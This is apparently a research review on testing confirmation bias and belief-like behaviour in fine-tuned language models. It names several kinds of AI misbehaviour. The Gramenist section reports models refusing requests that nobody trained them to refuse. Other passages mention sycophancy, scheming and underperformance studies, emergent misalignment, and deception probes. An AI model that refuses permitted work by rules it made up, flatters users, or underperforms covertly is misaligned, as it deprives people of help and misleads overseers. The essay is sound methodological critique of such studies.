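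Training can change this habit of testing. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on tests it had proposed while following the Think-in-Opposites instructions. Without the instructions, the fine-tuned model solved 64% of the games, up from 41%, and its ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.33. It also improved from 57% to 77% on a different puzzle, in which the player puts objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. Number games contain no information about the machine, so the training seems to have changed how the model searches for evidence in general. The smaller Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way on its own tests, showed no clear improvement on the machine puzzle.

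### Answering yes to everything

Confirmation bias can affect how someone uses evidence as well as how they search for it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested how models use evidence they are given. They generated 900 conversations about invented things, with names like Kitylu, that a model can't have learned about in training. Each conversation sets out some general rules and asks whether a conclusion follows, then adds one fact at a time and asks again.

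In a classic problem of this type, heavy blocks are normally on the table and block A is heavy, so block A is presumably on the table. If a new fact then makes block A an exception to the rule, that conclusion no longer follows. In the benchmark, a program works out whether the correct answer after each fact is yes, no or unknown. Some conversations involve "default" reasoning, with chains of general rules like the one about blocks, while others involve "inheritance" reasoning, with categories that pass their properties down to their members.

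The model's previous answer stands in for its belief. Sadhu and colleagues look at the moments when that answer was yes and calculate

gap = accuracy after a supporting fact − accuracy after a defeating fact

They tested nine models, one of them both with and without reasoning. Of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning type for which they could run a statistical test, 17 showed a significant difference, and they describe confirmation bias as nearly universal. These are some of the accuracies:

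| Model | Default, supporting fact | Default, defeating fact | Inheritance, supporting fact | Inheritance, defeating fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 95.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 97.6% | 30.7% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 93.5% | 68.6% |

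A strength of the design is that the conversation contains everything needed to answer, so strong prior knowledge can't justify a model's ignoring a defeating fact. Few other studies of models rule out that justification as clearly.

But a program that outputs "yes" whatever the input would have a gap of 100 percentage points, the largest possible. Its previous answer would always be yes, so it would be correct after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one. It wouldn't favour some facts over others, because its output doesn't depend on them. In default reasoning, GPT-5.1 is correct 97.0% of the time after supporting facts and 3.5% after defeating ones, close to this program's 100% and 0%.

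To separate a preference for yes from a preference for the previous answer, researchers need cases in which the model has answered no and a new fact makes yes correct. A model that favours yes should switch easily, while a model that favours its previous answer should keep answering no. *DERELAB* doesn't analyse these cases. After a no, its conditions cover only new facts that shouldn't change the answer, and all other cases fall into a group that the analysis leaves out. This should be easy to fix, because the conversations already contain facts that restore a conclusion, for example when a reliable expert overrules a less reliable one.

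Two of the paper's other measures are relevant to this problem but don't solve it. One is the anchoring rate. Among stretches of conversation where the correct answer changes between the start and the end, it is the share in which the model finishes on its own opening answer and is wrong. A program that opened with the right answer and never changed it would score 100%. A program that always answered yes would be wrong only when the final correct answer wasn't yes, so it would score 50% if changes towards yes and away from it were equally common. In default reasoning, Qwen3-32B without reasoning scored 48% and GPT-5.1 scored 43%, so the anchoring rate can't exclude a simple preference for yes.

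In default reasoning, the researchers also asked whether each new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening, but gave the right answer about the conclusion after only 20% of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. Unlike the always-yes program, these models were clearly processing the facts. Sadhu and colleagues describe the gap as knowing that the evidence weakens the conclusion but failing to output the matching answer.

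Another possible explanation is that the models answered "unknown" where the benchmark expected "no". The instructions for inheritance reasoning define "no" as meaning that something blocks the property and "unknown" as meaning that the model can't tell. The instructions for default reasoning list "yes", "no" and "unknown" without defining them. Someone who learns that block A is an exception to the rule could reasonably say that they don't know where it is. A model that changes its answer from "yes" to "unknown" gets the same score as one that stays at "yes".

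This would explain why GPT-5-mini was almost perfect after a defeating fact in inheritance reasoning but so poor in default reasoning. Its anchoring rate in default reasoning was also only 2%, so it rarely finished on a wrong opening answer. Both Llama models often answered "unknown", which the paper calls evasion. Sadhu and colleagues describe GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as continuing to answer "yes", and a count of each wrong answer would show whether that is right.

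### What reasoning and question order change

On default reasoning tasks, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 percentage points without reasoning and 0.8 points with it. The 0.8-point gap is still one of the 17 significant results, though Sadhu and colleagues call it negligible. Reasoning made the model much more accurate after defeating facts and somewhat less accurate after supporting ones. Both changes would be expected if reasoning had removed a habit of answering yes, or if it had made the model less attached to its earlier answers.

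Jhaveri and colleagues tested the same model, Qwen3-32B, and found that reasoning made it look more biased, because the model proposed fewer tests that could contradict its guess. If both experiments measured one general tendency to protect a belief, reasoning should have moved both results in the same direction. It seems more likely that they measure two different skills, thinking of alternatives and working out what a set of rules implies.

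Sadhu and colleagues also swapped the order of their two questions for six models, asking about the effect of the new fact before asking whether the conclusion held. The gap stayed about the same for Gemma 4 31B and grew for the other five. Another Gemma 4 model, which had shown no bias in the original order, went from a gap of −0.7 points to 26 points. The gap therefore isn't just a product of the original question order, but the bias depends heavily on the format of the test.

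Swapping the order of the questions also weakened the evidence that models know more than they output. Gemma 4 31B labelled 97% of defeating facts correctly when it answered the main question first, but only 26% when it didn't, which is worse than choosing randomly among the three labels. The researchers acknowledge that much of the apparent understanding depended on the answer the model had just given.

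### Reasoning that returns to the first answer

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* looks at whether a model's written reasoning merely supports the answer it would have given anyway. The researchers used three small models with seven or eight billion weights. They first recorded the probability that a model gave to each option in a multiple-choice question when it answered immediately. These probabilities stand in for the belief, and their spread measures how strong it is:

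H = −(1/ln n) · Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

Here n is the number of options and Pᵢ is the probability of option i. H is 1 if all the options are equally likely, and a low H means a strong preference. For example, if one of five options has a probability of 90% and the other four are equally likely, H is about 0.29.

The models then wrote out their reasoning before answering. When Mistral 7B strongly preferred one answer to a common-sense question, its reasoning was shorter and more often supported that answer. It was especially likely to keep a wrong answer if it had been confident in it. Reasoning slightly lowered its accuracy on common-sense questions, from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised its accuracy on algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3%. The researchers think that people and models are more prone to confirmation bias on common-sense questions because these leave more room for interpretation.

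In a more direct test, one model was given reasoning that another had written in support of a different answer. OLMo2 7B adopted the answer in Mistral's reasoning 50% of the time when its own preference was strong and 78% of the time when it was weak. When the two models swapped roles, the figures were 51% and 83%.

A perfect reasoner would show the same pattern, since a strong starting view can survive an argument that overturns a weak one. The swap also used only reasoning that opposed the model's preference, so it can't show that the model treats opposing and supporting arguments unequally. The shorter explanations are weak evidence too, because familiarity with a question might cause both the confidence and the brevity.

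Still, this study is closer to the cake model's situation than the others. The starting answers come from the weights, though pretraining put them there rather than fine-tuning. The researchers also measured each preference before the model wrote any reasoning, so they didn't have to infer it from the behaviour they wanted to explain.

### Confidence that moves in a predictable direction

*Martingale Score* looks for bias in how a model's confidence changes as it reasons. The name comes from a property of Bayesian updating. People should never expect new evidence to move their confidence in a particular direction, because if they did, they should change their confidence now.

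Suppose a baker is 70% confident that cakes bake at 450°F, thinks the only alternative is 350°F, and is about to open a cookbook that is right 80% of the time. There is a 62% chance that the book says 450°F, which would raise the baker's confidence to 90.3%, and a 38% chance that it says 350°F, which would lower it to 36.8%. The average of those two results, weighted by their chances, is

0.62 × 90.3% + 0.38 × 36.8% = 70%

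So on average the baker should expect to end up exactly where they started. If b is the starting confidence and Δb is the change, the rule is that the expected value of Δb is zero for every b. The researchers test it by fitting a straight line through many cases:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ · b + ε

The Martingale Score, M, is the estimated slope β₁, while β₀ is a constant and ε is the variation that the line doesn't explain. If M is 0.1, the change in confidence is on average 8 percentage points higher when confidence starts at 90% than when it starts at 10%. A positive score therefore means that high confidence tends to grow relative to low confidence.

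The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from a web forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, read each model's reasoning and rated how confident the model sounded at each stage. When the models reasoned on their own, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for papers. Each score is for a single step of reasoning, so the effect could add up over a long answer.

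A model's expressed confidence can differ from its actual confidence, and the paper acknowledges that it uses "belief" loosely. Many people begin an explanation cautiously and state their full view at the end. Suppose a model has a settled credence, but its early wording conveys a probability only 80% as far from 50%. A credence of 90% would sound like 82% at first and 90% at the end, and a credence of 10% would sound like 18% and then 10%. The score would be 0.25, although the model's credence never changed and it didn't mishandle any evidence.

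Real underconfidence would have a similar effect. If a forecaster's 70% predictions come true 90% of the time, good evidence will keep pushing those predictions up. The rule about averages applies to what the forecaster expects, and actual results follow it only if the starting confidence was accurate.

The forecasting results give some reason to doubt that the models were just correcting their own underconfidence. That correction should have made forecasts more accurate, but set-ups with scores further from zero, in either direction, tended to produce less accurate ones. Random errors in the judge's first score are also unlikely to explain the positive results. A first score that is too high by accident makes the later change look too small, so these errors should push M down.

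Asking the models to think critically barely helped. Their average score was 0.072, compared with 0.075 without special instructions. Debate made more difference on forecasting questions. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. Perhaps a model reasoning alone tends to keep building the case it has begun, and an opponent interrupts this. But positive scores remained common when models debated whether to accept papers.

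The researchers studied how models reason on their own and left models' responses to new external evidence for later work. A positive score may therefore mean that a model's own reasoning moves it further toward a view. That is a plausible kind of confirmation bias, but it differs from treating outside evidence unfairly.

### Seeing an earlier answer and hearing advice against it

In the same experiment, a model can tend to keep its earlier answer and yet be easily swayed by advice. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with two possible answers and then advice from another model. They varied whether the model could see its earlier answer when it made its final choice.

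Researchers can hide a model's earlier answer from it, which is hard to do with people because they usually remember what they have just said. Models stuck to their earlier answer more when it was visible. But they also gave opposing advice more weight, relative to supporting advice, than Bayes' rule would justify.

Models' tendency to keep an earlier answer when they can see it resembles confirmation bias. A model might reasonably treat that answer as evidence that it had grounds for it, but it still has the same weights and question, so the earlier answer should add little. Models also give contrary advice too much weight, whereas confirmation bias would lead them to give it too *little*. Testing only one of these behaviours would make models seem either too stubborn or too easily swayed.

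A single conversation with the cake model could therefore give a misleading impression. If the model repeats 450°F after a user questions the figure, it may do so partly because its earlier answer is still in the conversation. Researchers could measure this effect by deleting that answer and presenting the same challenge again.

### Whose view does the model favour?

A model that favours evidence for a claim may be favouring the user's view rather than its own. Suppose a user mentions that they have always baked cakes at 450°F and asks the cake model to compare two test-kitchen reports. If it praises the report that supports 450°F, the reason could be confirmation bias or sycophancy. If the user prefers 350°F, sycophancy could hide a bias towards 450°F.

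Most of these experiments avoid the problem because no user states an opinion. A program answers the number guesses, and the new facts about invented objects are given without any opinion about the conclusion. Kumaran and colleagues presented their advice as another model's, so a model that yields to it isn't simply agreeing with the user. Training a model to be agreeable might still make it more likely to answer yes, which is another reason to check for that tendency in *DERELAB*.

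The results for the forum posts in *Martingale Score* are harder to interpret, because each post contains its writer's strongly held opinion. If a model drifted towards the writer's view by the same amount in every case, this would affect only β₀ in the regression, and M would stay the same. But a model that drifted further when it already leaned towards that view would get a higher M. The forum posts produced the highest average score, and sycophancy could account for part of that.

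To test whether the cake model favours its own answer or the user's, researchers could restart the same conversation with a user who prefers 450°F, one who prefers 350°F and one who expresses no preference. The users should claim no expertise, because it can be reasonable to defer to an expert. If the model rates the 450°F report higher in all three conversations, it is favouring its own answer, as long as the reports are equally good and the researchers swap the temperatures between them. If its rating follows the user's preference, it is being sycophantic. It could easily do both, in which case the conversation with no stated preference gives the best estimate of its own bias.

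## How should fine-tuning results be described?

Researchers usually have to describe a fine-tuned model's behavior before anyone has run all the tests that would show whether it holds a belief or treats evidence unfairly. If they write that the cake model "retained" 450°F, "believes" it or "refuses to accept" a correction, readers will take these as different findings even if the transcripts are the same. Ordinary verbs such as "says" can mislead too. Freire and colleagues point out that "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourages readers to imagine someone who intends to speak.

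### Morgan's canon and the signing apes

Morgan's canon comes from the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in 1894 that we shouldn't explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan had watched his fox terrier, Tony, learn to open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony used to push his head between the railings to look out, and one day he happened to lift the latch. He fumbled less and less over about three weeks, until he could open the gate as if he understood latches.

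Morgan later added that the canon allows a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. For the cake model, that evidence could come from its oven code and repair budgets.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when the field of ape language research was careless in describing its results. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many people took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings, but she might just have signed "water" for the water and "bird" for the bird. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how often she produced nonsensical combinations.

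Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was at first enthusiastic about teaching apes to sign, and had a chimpanzee of his own, Nim. He recorded Nim's sessions, counted what happened in them, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, repeated his requests for an orange with no grammatical structure. The apes may have learned to keep signing until they got a treat.

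Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals that people don't want it to have. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This result is consistent with models simply following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest replacing menacing scenarios with innocuous ones. For example, nobody worries if a model wavers when its instructions favour one dessert and other information favours another, though the conflict has the same form as in some of the alarming experiments.

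The transcript in which a Qwen model mentions 350°F and then settles on 450°F is a single anecdote, a little like Washoe's swan. It shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens or how often the original model does something similar. An experimenter who tells a model that it "clearly believes" in 450°F, and then argues with it, may also be prompting it to play a stubborn character.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that the comparison with apes has limits. Language models are improving quickly, so a negative result about one model may not hold for its successor. The researchers also think using mental terms is sometimes reasonable, and they don't claim that AI systems can't scheme.

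### How much depends on the judge

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, ask researchers to state which of three kinds of claim they are making:

- **Behavioural:** what a model does, how often, and under which test. An example is that the cake model answers 450°F to a certain share of direct questions.
- **Functional:** what the behaviour leads to, across a reasonable range of prompts and users. An example is that bakers who follow the model's advice burn more cakes.
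- **Causal-mechanistic:** why the behaviour happens. An example is that a particular internal representation produces the 450 in the oven code.

The last kind needs an intervention, such as altering the representation and checking that the code changes as predicted. But the kinds don't have to be established in order. Researchers could show that the advice burns cakes without knowing the model's internal states, or find what causes the answer without showing that the answer does any harm. Readers tend to take words like "intends" as causal claims, and Gupta and colleagues want authors to use weaker wording when they have only behavioural evidence.

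Even purely behavioural results can be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues show this for emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 harmless exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. They asked it open-ended questions and had GPT-4o mini score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for agreement with human values. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for values.

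Of 918 coherent answers, 54 were misaligned, or 5.88%. Another copy was trained on 200 ordinary factual answers that involved things like manure and stool samples, and its rate was 47 out of 1,039, or 4.52%. An earlier study that trained a model on deliberately harmful code had reported 4.01%. A rate of around 5% after sinister training therefore isn't enough to conclude that the sinister content was responsible. But Gupta and colleagues report no rate for Llama before fine-tuning, so we don't know how much of the misbehaviour the harmless training added.

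They also rescored the same answers from the model with unpopular tastes, changing only the method of scoring:

| Judge | Score used | Misaligned, boundary scores excluded | Misaligned, boundary scores included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Most likely score | 3.72% | 9.62% |
| GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| GPT-5 mini | Single score | 8.02% | 12.87% |

The rate more than triples, from 3.7% to 12.9%, although the model's answers haven't changed. Much of the problem comes from scores exactly on the threshold. For a model trained on a legal dataset, counting a score of exactly 30 as misaligned raised the rate from 26.87% to 42.00%, so about 15% of its answers must have scored exactly 30.

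The weighted average avoids this by using all the scores the judge considered likely:

score = Σ s · P(s)

P(s) is the probability that the judge assigns to score s. If the judge assigns 60% to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 20, the most likely score is 30, which is on the boundary, but the average is 26.

Tests of implanted claims that rely on a judge model also need a baseline, which comes from running the same judge with the same instructions on the original model's answers. The judge might classify 75% of the cake model's answers about bakery costs as fitting the 450°F story. That is much stronger evidence that fine-tuning had an effect if the baseline is 5% than if it is 40%.

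Measurements of a model's internal states need similar checks. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception. When the model said false things without meaning to fool anyone, because it was being sarcastic, playing a game of wrong answers or reciting an actor's line, the probes labelled 87% to 100% of its responses as deceptive. The probes did better on translations and paraphrases of lies, with error rates below 36%. Describing them as detecting an intention to deceive would therefore be inaccurate for most of the sarcastic responses.

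### Sports teams and political opinions

When fine-tuning changes a model's answers on an unrelated subject, the direction of the change affects how strongly it suggests that the model has acquired a belief. Terry (2026) shows this in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. Terry trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name a favourite sports team, one on 99 examples with teams from the American South and the other on 98 with teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

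Each model then answered nine political questions on a scale from 0 to 9. Both models' answers to many of the questions had shifted far from the original model's, but mostly in the same way. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, whereas both new models occasionally rated theirs at 1.

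The coastal model also sometimes answers 1, so the Southern model's 1 can't be explained by saying that it learned to like Southern teams and picked up conservative beliefs along with them. That explanation would have seemed obvious if Terry had trained only the Southern model.

Terry suggests two less interesting explanations. The original model usually denied having opinions, and the training may have taught the new models to express opinions of any kind. Or the training may have made them less coherent. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain its answer of 1 for gay marriage, it once replied that the answer should have been 9, and another time that marriage equality is a basic human right. Training a third copy to name favourite colours would help test these explanations. If its political answers changed in the same way, the sports teams probably didn't cause the change.

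### Does GPT-4o have cognitive dissonance?

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort that people are thought to feel when their attitudes and actions conflict. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of smokers who learn that smoking is dangerous. Instead of quitting, they may dispute the evidence or remember a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes. In a standard experiment, people write an essay defending a position they oppose. The theory predicts that their attitudes will move towards that position, especially if they feel they chose to write the essay.

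In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a version of this task. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated subject, and then rate him on four seven-point questions. They told it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge, but its ratings still shifted toward the essay's position. In a second study with 900 runs, they ordered the model to write a particular essay in some runs, and in others told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful.

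The gap between the two essay groups was larger when GPT-4o was offered a choice (d = 4.18) than when it wasn't (d = 3.23). Here, d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by human standards, but repeated runs of one model may well vary less than different people do. A large d therefore doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o's ratings moved further along the scale than people's do.

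Lehr and colleagues recognised that a favourable essay might make favourable text more likely afterwards, but argued that this couldn't explain why choice mattered. They had another model rate the essays, and differences in quality didn't account for the effect of choice either. They concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, found that GPT-4o's ratings shifted whether the model had written the essay or the user had supplied one in their message. This is hard to explain as GPT-4o reconciling its attitudes with its own behaviour. But Cummins and colleagues reran only the first study, so they didn't test the effect of choice, which Lehr and colleagues consider the best evidence. They argue that small changes in a prompt often have odd effects on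 language models, and that these effects can be explained without assuming the model has a self.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues write that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient, and that new data undermine the criticism. "Mimics" is a safer word than "has", though their original conclusion about selfhood claimed more than a shift in ratings. A further experiment could combine the two designs by offering the model a choice, in many different wordings, and then supplying an essay it didn't write. If choice still increased the shift, the explanation wouldn't need to involve the model having written the essay.

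People may not behave this way either, so calling GPT-4o's behaviour humanlike assumes something about humans that psychologists still dispute. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* tested 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students who had a choice were no more likely to change their attitudes than those who had none. A reanalysis in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* found that people who reported feeling free did bring their attitudes into line with the essay. But the researchers hadn't assigned that feeling at random, and people who had come to agree with their essays might have remembered having more freedom.

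### What cautious wording can hide

Describing every result as a learned association can mislead, just as mental terms can, because researchers may stop looking for effects that an association wouldn't produce. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against judging models by human standards without a good reason. They discuss competence in general, not belief, but researchers could make both of the mistakes they identify when studying the cake model.

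A model can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the sentences. Hu and Frank found that models often seemed worse at grammar when they were asked. The question added a demand that had little to do with grammar. Similarly, a model that fails when it has to answer immediately may succeed when it can write out its reasoning.

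Previously learned responses can also interfere with what a model has learned since. Researchers who trained small networks to do a kind of arithmetic found that a network could develop a general method while its memorised answers still interfered, and that it got better at new problems only after training had removed those answers. Similar interference could make the cake model write 350 in its oven code even if it believed the temperature should be 450°F. This is one reason Grzankowski and colleagues are wary of concluding much from a single failure.

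The other mistake is to dismiss an ability because a model's method isn't the human one. A network with a general method for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way. Likewise, the cake model's internal workings could be quite unlike a baker's without its use of 450°F being a mere habit. How well the model handles unfamiliar cases matters more than whether it works the way a baker does.

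One experiment found a kind of generalisation that would be easy to miss if the results were described only as learned associations. For *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training* (2025), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn trained a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to answer questions as a Catholic would. The training data included statements that certain things are wrong, but no examples of refusing to help with them. It also included some refusals for unrelated reasons, such as because a question was gibberish or asked for live information.

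The model then refused about 80% of roughly 40 requests that conflicted with Catholic teaching, such as one for arguments in favour of abortion. It refused 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. When trained without the unrelated refusals, it refused only about 17% of the requests that conflicted with Catholic teaching.

Many Catholics have written about refusing to do things, so the model could have been copying a familiar character. To make that less likely, 1a3orn invented a religion called Gramenism, which worships grass and forbids growing or eating a single crop on its own. A model was trained on Gramenist teachings, with no examples of a Gramenist refusing anything. It refused about 60% of requests that violated those teachings, including one for help with planting a lawn of a single kind of grass.

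These are preliminary results from small models, and another model judged the refusals. The Gramenist model also made mistakes, such as giving a recipe for single-grain bread and praising it for honouring the unity of one grain, the reverse of what the religion teaches. 1a3orn doesn't conclude that popular chatbots' refusals come from moral beliefs, and expects many of them to be rote. But "the model learned to output Gramenist sentences" would still be a poor description of the experiment, because it gives no reason to expect the refusals.

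### The cake result at three strengths

Suppose researchers have trained the cake model, tried to correct it, and now want to publish. They could describe the result in any of these ways, with figures invented for illustration:

| Description | Possible wording | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | "After training on 1,000 correct recipes, the model still answered 450°F to 85% of direct questions." | The original model answers the same questions |
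| Belief-like behaviour | "The model also used 450°F in oven code, safety advice and cost estimates that its training documents never covered." | A twin trained on the same documents with 350°F in place of 450°F |
| Confirmation bias | "The model gave evidence for its trained temperature more weight than equally strong evidence against it." | Both twins read the same balanced evidence |

The first wording describes only behaviour. Testing it requires repeated runs and a clear rule for what counts as an answer, but not a settled view of what a belief is. Comparison with the original model's score shows that the training produced the answer.

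The second wording requires a comparison with the twin because training on forty thousand documents about baking could change a model in many ways unrelated to the temperature. The model might mention ovens more often, write longer budgets or become worse at telling fact from fiction. The twin should share those changes. If only the 450°F model sets the oven to 450 and predicts that it will wear out sooner, the difference must come from the temperature figure. Terry's coastal model was the same kind of control for the Southern one.

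A representationalist would accept "belief" without the "-like" only if researchers also altered the internal state behind these answers and saw them change together.

To test the third wording, researchers could show both twins the same two equally good test-kitchen reports, one supporting 450°F and the other 350°F. If each twin discounted the report that contradicted its own temperature, they would become more confident in opposite answers after reading the same reports. If both instead moved towards 450°F, the cause would more likely be the order of the reports or some feature of the 450°F report.

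An invented pastry would make this test fairer than a cake does. The original model already gives 350°F as the correct oven temperature for a cake, so one twin is trained to contradict that answer and the other to repeat it. Neither twin would have an earlier answer for an invented pastry.

Developers can act before the third experiment. If people are getting dangerous advice about commercial ovens from the cake model, developers can withdraw the model based on the first experiment. Gupta and colleagues also distinguish acting on uncertain evidence, which is sometimes right, from describing it as settled.

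### Matching the remedy to the description

If the problem is retention, developers can check whether the model ever learned the correct recipes, add more varied ones, remove leftover documents with the 450°F temperature, or change the order and length of training. They should then test the oven code as well as the direct answer.

If the model weighs evidence unfairly, it makes more sense to try prompting it to consider the opposite. The developer could instruct it to check, before rating a report, whether it would have found the same faults if the report had supported the other temperature. Similar prompts helped most models find hidden number rules, though partly by giving them a better search method. Nobody has shown that such prompts make a fine-tuned model weigh evidence against its trained answer more fairly.

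Such a prompt can't replace retraining, because it doesn't change the weights. It could also make a model too ready to doubt its answers. The model might give up 450°F after reading a careful test-kitchen report, and then give up 350°F after reading a poor one. Developers should therefore test the prompt with weak evidence as well as strong, and on models whose trained answer is correct.
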